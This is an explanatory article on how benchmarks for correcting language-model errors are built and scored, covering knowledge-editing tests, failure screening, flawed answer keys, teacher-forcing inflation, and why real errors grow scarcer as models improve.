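# Benchmarks built from model errors, and why they get harder to build as models improve

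## What an error-correction test is and why it needs the model's own mistakes

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Most are capability benchmarks, which measure a model by giving it every question and reporting the percentage it answers correctly. An error-correction test uses similar material to measure how well a remedy works. The tester starts with questions that a model got wrong, applies the remedy, asks the questions again and counts how many answers are now right.

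Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Some of what they learn is false, and some of it goes out of date. Retraining a whole model to repair a few facts is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper remedies. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes what a trained model answers about a chosen fact. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as updating outdated or incorrect information without retraining the entire model. In self-correction, a model revises a response after producing it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as using language models to refine language models' responses during inference, when the model is in use rather than in training. Error-finding only detects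 mistakes. In *ProcessBench* (2024), for example, a model must name the earliest wrong step in a worked solution to a mathematics problem, or report that all the steps are correct.

### One question followed through

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?" as its illustration. A model answers "Ilya Sutskever". That was correct until 14 May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would take over the post. The correct answer is now Pachocki, who still had that title in November 2026 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

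Researchers who edit models usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is OpenAI, the relation is "chief scientist", and the edit changes the object from Sutskever to Pachocki. Some editing methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Others leave the weights unchanged and store the new fact in an external memory that the system consults when it gets a question. The tester then asks the question again. If the answer is "Pachocki", the edit has corrected the mistake, at least for this wording of the question.

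Suppose a model answered "Pachocki" from the start. The tester applies the edit, asks again and gets "Pachocki" again. A perfect edit and an edit with no effect would both produce this result, so the retest gives no evidence about whether the method can correct errors. It could only show whether the edit had turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is worth knowing but is a different property.

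The same problem is harder to see across a whole set of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model answers 900 of them correctly before any correction. A correction method that does nothing will score 90%, and one that repairs half of the mistakes and breaks nothing will score 95%. Someone who sees only these scores will think both methods are good and nearly equal, although the first is worthless. On the 100 failed questions alone, the scores are 0% and 50%. This is why Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from questions that the model had already answered wrongly, which fixes the score before editing at 0%.

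### How a builder makes the test

The work goes in a fixed order, and most of the vocabulary of the subject belongs to one step or another.

1. The builder collects questions. Together they form the pool, the full set of candidates from which the test will come. For knowledge editing the pool is often a large batch of triples from a public database such as Wikidata, which the builder turns into questions by rule.
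2. The builder obtains an answer key for each question: the reference answer, label or hidden test against which a response is right or wrong. For the chief-scientist question the key is a name. For a programming task it is usually a set of tests that the code must pass.
3. The model answers every question in the pool, with no remedy in place.
4. The builder applies a failure screen, a rule that keeps a question only if one or more models get it wrong. A question that the screen keeps is a survivor. The model whose failures decide the matter is the screening model, and it is often the same model that will later receive the remedy.
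5. The builder verifies the survivors. A survivor is so far only a disagreement between a model and a key. It counts as a valid failure if the question is sound, the key is correct and the model's answer really is wrong.
6. The tester applies the remedy: an edit to the weights, say, or a prompt that has the model check its work.
7. The tester asks the question again and scores the new answer against the key. Tests of knowledge editing usually add other questions at this point, such as rephrasings of the original and questions about unrelated facts that the edit should have left alone.

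Verification is the easiest step to skip, because the test still runs and produces a score without it. Suppose the builder took the answer keys from a list compiled in April 2024, so the key for the chief-scientist question is "Sutskever". An up-to-date model answers "Pachocki", the scoring program marks it wrong, and the question passes the failure screen. The tester then "corrects" the model to "Sutskever" and records a success, so the editing method gets credit for making the model worse. Because a failure screen keeps every question on which the model and the key disagree, even when the key is wrong, wrong keys tend to accumulate among the questions that remain.

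The question itself may be defective. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) give examples in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* from datasets used in editing research. One item asks for Tom Hanks's profession and has "actor" as its key, although a Google search lists thirteen professions for him. A model that answers "film producer" will be marked wrong even though it has made no mistake. Another item is the claim "Los Angeles is known for its food", which the dataset labels as false. Hase and colleagues argue that a model could reasonably respond to such items by disputing that they have a definite truth value, but a scoring program that accepts only "true" or "false" cannot credit that response.

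Faults in the scoring are the remaining possibility. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a routine for sorting all of this out. Each task in that benchmark has a model change a document and then undo the change, so that the result ought to match the original. The builders ran two OpenAI models on 2,125 such tasks, five times each, and flagged every task on which both models scored below 80%. A language model then sorted the flagged tasks by cause:

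- the output was correct in meaning, but the scoring program failed to recognise it;
- the instructions were such that even a perfect model could not have completed the round trip;
- the instructions were clear and the model failed through its own limitations.

The builders fixed the scoring program where it had caused the failure, rewrote or deleted bad instructions, discarded the outdated results and repeated the whole loop until it settled. They counted a failure as valid only if it came from the model's own limitations. This routine is more careful than screening for failures alone, but the language model that sorts the failures can misjudge a case, and a task that only one of the two models fails is never inspected.

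### Natural errors and planted errors

The steps above yield natural errors, which a model makes on its own while answering. Instead of searching for these, a builder can insert mistakes, called planted errors. The builder then knows where each mistake is and what the correct version looks like. This matters most in tests of self-correction and error-finding, which use a long answer or a piece of code with a flaw somewhere inside it.

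In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used both planted and natural errors to study "critics", models that review code written by another model. For the planted set, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. For the natural set, they used programs that had already received a low score from a human rater who had pointed out a clear problem. They planted bugs because many unaltered answers contain no severe problem, and a contractor may well overlook one that does exist. A planted bug gives them a known error to check the critic's review against.

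McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs do not come from the natural distribution of model errors. Success at finding them may not carry over to the mistakes that a model makes by itself. Their natural bugs are also skewed towards ones that people find easy to spot, because a person had already caught every one of them.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in step-by-step reasoning, between wrong steps that a program injected and wrong steps that the model under study generated itself. The test cuts the reasoning off just after the first wrong step, lets the model continue, and checks whether the model acknowledges the mistake in the next step and repairs it in the step after that.

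Planted errors make up for the scarcity of natural ones, and they also help show why a model fails to correct itself. A model that leaves a mistake standing may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) mentions the rarity of errors as one difficulty in studying self-correction but puts more weight on telling these two causes apart. The benchmark places an identical mistake once in the user's message and once in the model's own response. If the model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own response, missing knowledge cannot be the explanation. Natural errors do not allow as clean a comparison, because the model has by definition left each of them uncorrected in its own response, so its starting score there is always zero.

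Test builders can also get natural errors easily by setting the model up to make a poor first attempt. Kamoi and colleagues object to this practice. They ask that a test of whether a model can correct itself start from the "best-possible" initial response, meaning one produced with full effort and with whatever information the correction stage will be able to use. Their example of an unfair set-up is a method that uses a search engine only at the correction stage, when the model could have searched before it answered. The mistakes in such a test are real, but the correction method gets credit for fixing errors that a better first attempt would have avoided.

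### Why each better model needs a new test

Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing, one of which is that error correction "requires targeted, model-dependent testing strategies". Almost all evaluations of editing methods had measured how well a method turns a true answer into a false one, for instance by making a model place the Space Needle in London. These counterfactual edits are convenient because researchers can use any fact the model gets right and do not have to search for its mistakes. But they do not show how well a method repairs mistakes, and Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which injecting a falsehood was easier than correcting a mistaken belief. They recommend that researchers report success on known errors instead. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) later proposed judging editing methods by how well they correct a model's errors in question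 answering.

Known errors, however, always belong to a particular model. Hase and colleagues conclude that an error-correction benchmark has to specify which errors it is meant to fix and which models it expects to have them. The chief-scientist question belongs in a test for a model whose training text ended in 2023. A successor with training text from 2025 will probably answer "Pachocki" without help, which makes the question useless for that model, however carefully it was verified. The builder has to run the new model over the pool, then screen and verify again.

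Every benchmark has this problem to some extent, as Hase and colleagues concede, since there is no point in building a test that models already pass. But a capability benchmark stays useful for a good while as models improve. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% is the kind of change it is meant to measure, while the same rise halves the number of mistakes available for an error-correction test.

The remaining errors are also harder to build a test from. Hase and colleagues argue that as language models become more knowledgeable, errors appear only on increasingly difficult questions, which are the hardest to collect data for. They give graduate-level science as an example of a field where labelled questions are extremely difficult to gather. A full test of knowledge editing also covers what else should change when a fact changes, and this can be hard to settle even for simple facts. If biologists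 discover a new species and a model learns that it is a vertebrate, most people could not say what probability the model should now assign to the species being venomous, and experts might reasonably disagree. Few people could even attempt such a judgement for a graduate-level fact.

The central difficulty with error-correction tests is that each better model needs a new set of valid failures, and each new set tends to be smaller, less typical of the questions people ask, and harder to verify. Hase and colleagues argue for this from the general trend, but do not measure how fast the errors run out or how much harder the answer keys become to verify.

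Hase and colleagues consider two ways to test error correction when a model makes few errors of its own. The first is to test edits on facts newer than the model's training text, which the model should not already know. The chief-scientist question is an example. They call this approach promising but doubt whether such edits represent the ones people most want to make, particularly corrections to older facts that the model has misunderstood. Adding news that a model has never seen, such as Pachocki's appointment, is different from replacing a popular misconception it has absorbed, and a method that can do one may not be able to do the other. The second is to induce errors in a model on purpose and then try to edit them away. This would provide errors to correct in any model, however good, but the results might depend too much on how the researchers had induced them.

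## Knowledge editing tests and where their errors come from

Every test of knowledge editing starts with a list of facts to change. Researchers have drawn these lists from existing question sets, invented falsehoods, questions that a model had failed, and facts that changed after the model's training. A success rate of 95% means something different in each case, and only some of the lists consist of mistakes the model makes.

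### The edit and its scores

Huang and colleagues write an edit as e = (s, r, o, o*), where (s, r, o) is the original triple and o* is the new object. In a test of error correction, o should be the wrong answer that the model being tested gives. In many editing datasets, o is the value listed in the dataset, and no one has checked whether the model gives that answer.

After the edit, the tester can ask several kinds of question:

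- Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is success on the edited question itself.
- Generalization is success on other forms of the same question. HalluEditBench uses rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions.
- Portability is success on questions whose answers follow from the new fact. The answer to "Where is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI born?" should change from Russia to Poland.
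- Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated answers that the edit leaves alone. The edit should not affect who the model thinks is OpenAI's chief executive.

HalluEditBench adds a robustness score. The tester tells the edited model that its answer is wrong, up to ten times in a row, and records how often the model keeps its answer.

Papers use these names for rather different measurements. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first measured specificity with randomly chosen unrelated facts. The unedited model, GPT-2 XL, got 24.2% of these right, and after editing with each of seven methods it got between 23.2% and 24.9%. They concluded that the measure was not sensitive to damage, because an edit is most likely to unintentionally affect similar subjects. So they also asked about these neighbouring subjects. For example, an edit that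 moves the Eiffel Tower to another city should leave the Louvre in Paris. On these questions, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) cut the score of another model, GPT-J, from 83.0% to 10.3%.

Their efficacy score for the same edits is lenient. It counts an edit as a success whenever the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, so a model can pass without producing the new object if a third answer is more probable than both.

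### Question sets that nobody checked against the model

Knowledge editing researchers adopted zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a dataset from 2017, some time after its release. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, each record has a factual statement, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. The tester edits the statement into the model and then prompts the model for it, but does not check whether the model knew the fact before the edit.

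Huang and colleagues ran that check on Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using zsRE and two other common datasets. They then applied five editing methods. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced, finds a layer that is important for recalling facts and rewrites part of it. MEMIT spreads similar changes over several layers. FT-L and FT-M fine-tune a single layer. LoRA trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

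| | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.40 | 37.49 | 61.35 |
| After FT-L | 56.30 | 53.82 | 66.70 |
| After MEMIT | 97.10 | 95.86 | 94.68 |
| After ROME | 97.37 | 96.86 | 95.91 |
| After FT-M | 100.00 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| After LoRA | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On WikiBio, a method that did nothing would score 61.35%. FT-L scores 66.70%, which could look decent, but it gained only 5.35 of the 38.65 available points, or 14%. Huang and colleagues object to this distortion, which is serious for weak methods.

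Questions the model already answered correctly before editing can make a poor method look respectable, but they cannot explain the scores near 100%. ROME raises the score on WikiData-recent from 47.40% to 97.37%, so it must have corrected about 95% of the wrong answers, or more if it broke any that were right. If ROME and FT-M are mediocre at correcting errors, something else must have inflated their scores.

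### Facts made false on purpose

Meng and colleagues had a different complaint about existing benchmarks. Earlier research had found that these often asked for new answers the model already considered likely, which makes editing look easier than it is. To test harder edits, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each replace a true fact with a false one the model should initially consider unlikely. They started each record with a true triple from Wikidata and replaced its object with one from another triple with the same relation, so that, for example, one city replaces another.

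"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for understanding how a model stores knowledge, not as a practical way to train large models. False facts suit that purpose because they make an edit's effects easy to identify. If GPT-2 XL describes Pierre Curie as a physician after an edit that makes medicine his field, it almost certainly did not learn this from its training text, so the edit must be responsible. Counterfactual edits also stay easy to create as models improve, because a model that knows more has more true facts to overwrite.

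Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the CounterFact records that Meng and colleagues tested, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%. In those records, the model lacked the correct association that the edit was supposed to overwrite.

A larger limitation is that overwriting a true belief may be a different task from repairing a false one. The facts a model gets right often appeared many times in its training text, while its mistakes may concern subjects that the text hardly mentioned or popular misconceptions that it repeated. A method that can redirect a well-established association might do worse with an obscure subject, where the model has little to redirect. It might do better with other corrections, because a true fact should fit with the rest of what the model has learned, whereas the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine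 conflicts with everything else the model has learned about him. Hase and colleagues cited evidence that correcting a mistaken belief is the harder task, but a test made of counterfactual edits cannot show which is harder.

Some researchers now make sure the model's starting belief is true. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, propose an editing method that confines each change to a narrow part of the model's internal representation, to disturb other knowledge less. They introduce knowledge editing as a way to correct factual errors, but their main test uses only CounterFact facts for which the unedited model generates the true answer. This selection is the reverse of a failure screen. Their running example changes the developer of Chrome from Google to Apple.

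Park and colleagues reasonably argue that without the filter, the efficacy score would mix changing facts the model knew with inserting facts it never knew, and the specificity score could not show whether existing knowledge had survived. The filter makes every model start at exactly 0% on efficacy and 100% on specificity. After 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, in batches of 100, SUIT reached 99.7% efficacy and 74.2% specificity, compared with 97.3% and 31.0% for AlphaEdit, the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

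That is a real gain in protecting other knowledge, but the 99.7% measures how often editing succeeded in making the model wrong. SUIT's test has the same 0% baseline as HalluEditBench, but it contains none of the model's own mistakes.

### Mistakes that the model made by itself

To build HalluEditBench, Huang and colleagues took 143,557 triples from Wikidata on 8 September 2024, covering 26 topics in nine domains such as geography, health and business. They removed every triple whose subject and relation also appeared with a different object. For example, Canada has diplomatic relations with both India and Greece, so a question about its diplomatic partners has more than one correct answer, and a program that checked for only one of them could not determine whether a different answer was wrong. They used rules to turn the remaining triples into questions, ran three models on them and, for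 each model, kept the questions where its answer differed from Wikidata's.

This produced 12,619 errors for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B. These totals are 9 to 10% of the raw triples, but those percentages are not error rates, because the models were tested only on the triples left after the removal step. Huang and colleagues then sampled about 2,000 errors per model for the benchmark. They had GPT-4o write the additional questions about rewordings, consequences and unrelated facts, and checked the results by hand.

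FT-M scored nearly 100% on the older datasets but corrected only around 60% of the errors made by Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. MEMIT's scores fell similarly. The two most effective methods, ICE and GRACE, both leave the original weights unchanged. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt. GRACE keeps a codebook of edits and adjusts the signals passing between the model's layers when a question matches an entry.

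No method did well on every score. GRACE had the best efficacy, but it made the models worse at answering reworded questions than they were before the edit. Only ICE improved performance on questions that needed two or more steps of reasoning, and only slightly. The unedited models scored above zero on both kinds of question because the failure screen had covered only the original wording. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, every method except FT-M and ICE had a locality score below 40%, so most answers to unrelated questions changed. ICE and GRACE also did poorly on robustness, despite their high efficacy.

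QAEdit, the benchmark in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, uses ordinary question-answering datasets instead of database entries. Its pool of 19,249 questions combines 3,610 that people typed into Google, from Natural Questions, with 11,313 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. GPT-4 paraphrased each question and identified its subject, which methods such as ROME need.

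The failure screen kept 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7b-chat (66% of the pool), 10,213 for Mistral-7b (53%) and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b (54%). The test then applied six methods to Llama-2-7b-chat, editing the model for one failed question at a time and restoring the original weights before each edit. The methods corrected 38.5% of the failures on average. FT-M corrected the most, at 61.1%, followed by ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%, while GRACE corrected 1.2%.

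The 38.5% and 96.8% in the paper's abstract seem to describe the same edits to the same model, scored in two ways. The abstract calls the 96.8% "previously reported", which reads like a figure from earlier publications, but it is also exactly what the same six methods average on the same QAEdit questions under the older scoring rules.

At least one of QAEdit's answer keys is wrong. The question asks for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, and the listed answer is the boxer Mary Kom. But Rukmini Devi Arundale was nominated in 1952, about thirty years before Kom was born.

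### Facts that changed after training

Builders can collect outdated facts, such as the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, in bulk by comparing an older copy of a database with a newer one. WikiBigEdit, which Thede, Roth and colleagues published in 2025, compares successive snapshots of Wikidata and turns new or changed triples into questions. Its first release has more than 500,000 questions. Because Wikidata keeps changing, builders can repeat the process for each new model, which makes this the easiest source of edits to renew.

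However, comparing snapshots shows that the database changed without testing what any particular model would have answered. Sometimes the world changed, as when OpenAI appointed Pachocki. But volunteers also add the birthplace of a composer who died long ago or fix a typo in an old entry, and a model may already have known these facts. WikiData-recent, listed in the table above, consists of recent Wikidata facts, yet Llama2-7B scored 47.40% on it before any edit.

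Even when the world did change, the model may not hold the old value. It might name a third person as OpenAI's chief scientist, or say that it does not know. The edit would then add a fact instead of replacing one. To find out which of these a score measures, a tester has to ask the model every question before editing and keep its answers. That amounts to running a failure screen, which is the work that the snapshots seemed to save.

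Some of the errors in HalluEditBench must also be answers that were once correct, because its answer keys date from September 2024 and its three models were trained on older text. Huang and colleagues name both outdated facts and gaps in a model's knowledge as causes of error, but they break down their results by domain, not by cause, so one cannot tell from their scores whether a method that updates outdated facts well is also good at removing misconceptions.

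### Why the scores fell

Huang and colleagues blame the inflated scores of earlier tests on questions that nobody had checked against the model, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* attributes most of the inflation to how testers scored the answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the tokens before it. Under teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training, the tester replaces the model's own earlier tokens with the correct ones before asking for the next. In the paper's example, the question is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model begins with "Beyoncé", but the tester feeds in "BC", and the model continues correctly with "Jean". It gets the next word wrong, receives the correct one, and finishes with "Toby" and "Gad". Three of the five words match, so the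 answer scores 60%. Without teacher forcing, the same model writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero.

Teacher forcing also reveals the length of the answer. The test stops where the answer key ends, so the tester never sees what the model would have written next.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* scores the same edits under the older rules and under stricter ones to separate the effect of scoring from the effect of the questions. Under the stricter rules, the model gets a short instruction before the question and writes freely until it stops, and another language model judges the result. Averaged over the methods and three models, efficacy falls from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. QAEdit contains only questions the models had failed, while the zsRE questions were not screened. Both have the same average under the older rules,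 so screening for failures did not lower those scores.

Another experiment changes the rules one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are efficacy in per cent. WISE is a method that stores edits in a separate memory.

| Scoring rules | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
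| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, the biggest drop comes in the last row. The paper calls teacher forcing the most severe fault, but it counts the leaked length as part of that fault. Feeding the model the correct words accounts for a smaller drop by itself than cutting off whatever follows them, at least when the changes are made in this order.

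The last drop may not consist entirely of failed corrections. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another gave the expected answer and then added irrelevant facts about the same person. The stricter score rightly penalizes both answers, since a user would find them poor. But a researcher who wants to know whether the edit added the new fact to the model could reasonably prefer the score that ignores everything after the name.

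The results for FT-M and GRACE also help explain HalluEditBench's lower scores. Under the older rules, FT-M scores 100% on every dataset and every model in the comparison, including on QAEdit's screened failures. If Huang and colleagues had changed only the questions, FT-M should have stayed close to 100% on HalluEditBench. It fell to around 60%, close to its 61.1% on QAEdit with the same Llama 2 model under the stricter rules. Their main results therefore probably used stricter scoring than their table of older datasets, which follows an earlier paper's set-up. *The Mirage of Model Editing* lists HalluEditBench among the studies that inherited teacher forcing, which fits the table of older datasets well but is hard to reconcile with FT-M's 60%.

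GRACE ranked first for efficacy in HalluEditBench and last in QAEdit. Both benchmarks used questions that the model had failed, so the source of the errors is very unlikely to explain the difference. In the step-by-step experiment, GRACE loses more than half of its score when an instruction precedes the question. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' own finding that GRACE does badly on any wording other than the one it was edited with.

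The evidence therefore suggests that scoring is the main cause of the near-perfect results. Huang and colleagues fix the starting score at 0%, so their design can show how methods compare on a particular model's real errors. It cannot show why scores are lower than on older datasets, because the questions changed and the scoring probably did too. *The Mirage of Model Editing* keeps the questions and edits fixed, so it can attribute the fall in scores to the change in scoring. But it never compares screened with unscreened questions under the stricter rules, where a failure screen would matter most.

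A simple calculation shows roughly how large that effect is. Llama-2-7b-chat already answers 34% of the QAEdit pool correctly. If a method repairs 38.5% of the remaining questions and breaks nothing, it scores 38.5% on the failures alone and about 59% on the whole pool. A method that does nothing scores 0% on the failures and 34% on the whole pool. Huang and colleagues are right that a failure screen is necessary even when the scoring is sound, although the lack of one did not cause most of the inflation they observed.

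The stricter average is highest on CounterFact, which uses counterfactual edits, at 55.7%, and lowest on QAEdit, which uses real errors, at 38.9%. The gap could arise because overwriting a known fact is easier than repairing a mistake. It could also have other causes, since the model completes statements in CounterFact but answers full questions on a wider range of subjects in QAEdit.

### Old datasets in newer papers

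Park and colleagues still used both CounterFact and zsRE in 2025, but scored them differently. Their main CounterFact score requires every token of the new answer to be the model's top prediction. Teacher forcing doesn't distort this score, because one wrong token fails the whole answer, and a model that gets every token right would have generated the same answer without it. The score still doesn't cover anything the model writes after the answer.

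On zsRE they kept teacher forcing with credit for each matching token, which gives the unedited Llama 3 a score of 35.9%. When they tried to apply their filter for known facts, which required the model to generate the reference answers to both the edited question and the unrelated one, only 144 of 19,086 records remained. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a model with a pre-edit accuracy of 36% on zsRE may not be able to answer 36% of the questions. The same caution may apply to the 37.49% that Huang and colleagues report for Llama2-7B.

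Park and colleagues attribute most of this to the form of the answers. Models tend to reply to zsRE's questions in full sentences, while the keys are bare names, and 4,902 of Llama 3's answers began with "the". Their example is a question about which airport China United Airlines is part of. The key is "Beijing Nanyuan Airport", and a model may reply that the airline "is part of Beijing Capital International Airport". This reply differs from the key in form, but also names a different airport. A screen that checks only for the exact key cannot distinguish a correct answer in the wrong format from a real mistake.

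The choice of facts matters most when a tester makes many edits to one model, as a company maintaining a model would have to. *The Mirage of Model Editing* made 1,000 edits in sequence, using questions that all three of its models had answered wrongly. The average success rate under the stricter rules fell to about 10%, and FT-M, the most durable method, averaged 40.5%. Park and colleagues also made 1,000 edits, and SUIT stayed above 98% on CounterFact for all three of their main models. Some failures are severe enough to appear with any list of facts. MEMIT, making one edit at a time to a Llama 3 model, ended at 0% in both studies. SUIT's far better result comes only from facts the models already had right, so it does not yet show that the method can repair 1,000 real mistakes.

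The models in these tests have stayed small. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. HalluEditBench and QAEdit use models of 7 to 8 billion, and Park and colleagues use models of 6 to 8 billion, with one additional test at 13 billion. Methods that rewrite weights need access to them, which rules out most commercial systems, and editing a larger model takes more computing time. Small models also make the tests easier to build, since each of the three in QAEdit fails more than half of the pool.

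## How the supply of errors shrinks and changes as accuracy rises

With small models like these, a builder hardly has to look for mistakes. Stronger models leave far fewer.

### How many questions a builder needs

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the pool correctly. Each question then has a chance of 1 − *a* of becoming a failure, so a pool of *N* questions yields *N*(1 − *a*) failures on average. A builder who wants *n* failures sets that equal to *n* and solves for *N*:

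*N* = *n* / (1 − *a*)

For a test with 1,000 failures, this gives:

| Accuracy of the model | Questions with answer keys needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 |

An increase in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a chart of capability scores, but it multiplies the builder's work by ten. The formula also assumes that every answer key is correct, so the builder actually needs more candidate questions than it predicts, to replace those discarded because their keys are wrong.

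A program can generate a million questions from Wikidata, but people can't feasibly write that many by hand. SimpleQA has 4,326 human-written questions, so a model that answered 99.9% of them correctly would get about four wrong.

### What a small set costs in precision

A builder can use fewer failures and accept a less precise result. If a remedy corrects a share *p* of *n* failures, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is roughly how far the measured rate would typically fall from the rate on an unlimited supply of similar failures. At a correction rate of 60%, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points with 100 failures and 1.5 points with 1,000. The usual 95% interval therefore runs from about 50% to 70% with 100 failures and from 57% to 63% with 1,000.

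Comparing two remedies is even harder. If each is tested on its own sample of 100 failures, their scores have to differ by about 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing both on the same failures usually lowers that threshold, because they tend to fail on the same questions. Results broken down by subject are less precise. If 100 failures are spread over nine domains, the number in HalluEditBench, each domain has about 11 failures and a standard error of 15 points.

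### A remedy that seems to get worse

A better model's errors are not a random sample of an older model's errors, as an invented example shows. The calculation so far doesn't account for this, because it counts every failure equally.

Suppose a pool contains 9,000 common facts and 1,000 rare ones. An older model misses 20% of the common facts and 80% of the rare ones, while a newer model misses 1% of the common facts and 50% of the rare ones. For each model, the same remedy fixes 90% of the errors about common facts and 50% of the errors about rare ones.

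| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole pool | 74% | 94% |
| Failures on common facts | 1,800 | 90 |
| Failures on rare facts | 800 | 500 |
| All failures | 2,600 | 590 |
| Rare facts as a share of failures | 31% | 85% |
| Failures the remedy fixes | 2,020 | 331 |
| Correction rate | 78% | 56% |

The remedy works exactly as well as before on each kind of fact, and the 22-point drop in the last row comes entirely from the change in the mix of facts. Someone who saw only that row would wrongly conclude that the remedy works less well on newer models.

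Reporting results for common and rare facts separately would reveal this, if the builder can tell them apart. But the newer model fails on only 90 common facts, and the builder would need to test 100,000 common facts to find 1,000 failures.

The effect depends on whether real models improve faster on common facts than on rare ones. If the newer model had halved both error rates, rare facts would still make up 31% of its failures and the remedy would still score 78%.

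### Which factual errors persist

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect more errors on facts that rarely appear in text. Its main example is birthdays. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Models seldom make this mistake about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts.

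A birthday is an arbitrary fact because no pattern lets anyone work it out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) credits earlier work by Kalai and Vempala with the contrast between arbitrary facts and systematic ones, which follow from underlying rules. A model can get a systematic fact right without having seen it, but to learn an arbitrary fact it needs text that states it.

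Kalai and colleagues estimate how many arbitrary facts a model lacks from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If one in five of a naturalist's sightings is of a species she has seen only once, about one in five of her next sightings will probably be of a species new to her. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday it gives only once, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthday it never gives. A model trained to imitate the text will tend to give a date for these people anyway.

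Their theorem puts a floor under the resulting error rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *T*)/√*T* − *δ*

Here *sr* is the singleton rate, *T* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a singleton rate of 20% implies errors on at least 20% of birthdays, but the correction terms can lower this bound substantially. At that singleton rate and with perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 7.7% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

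The theorem uses the facts a model saw once in training to estimate how many others the text left out. It does not show that models get the facts they saw once wrong. It applies to base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which the theorem does not count as an error. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations. Hallucination varied with the novelty of the training data as predicted, and it fell when they deliberately miscalibrated a model towards facts it had learned well.

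Other kinds of error decline more as models improve. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, but DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Reasoning cannot produce a stranger's birthday, however, so obscure facts should make up a growing share of the remaining errors. This shift is awkward for knowledge editing, because misconceptions are among the errors that Hase and colleagues thought people would most want to correct.

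The argument supports the direction of the change in the invented example but not its size, because Kalai and colleagues do not measure how error rates on common and rare facts changed between model generations.

### Current scores on short factual questions

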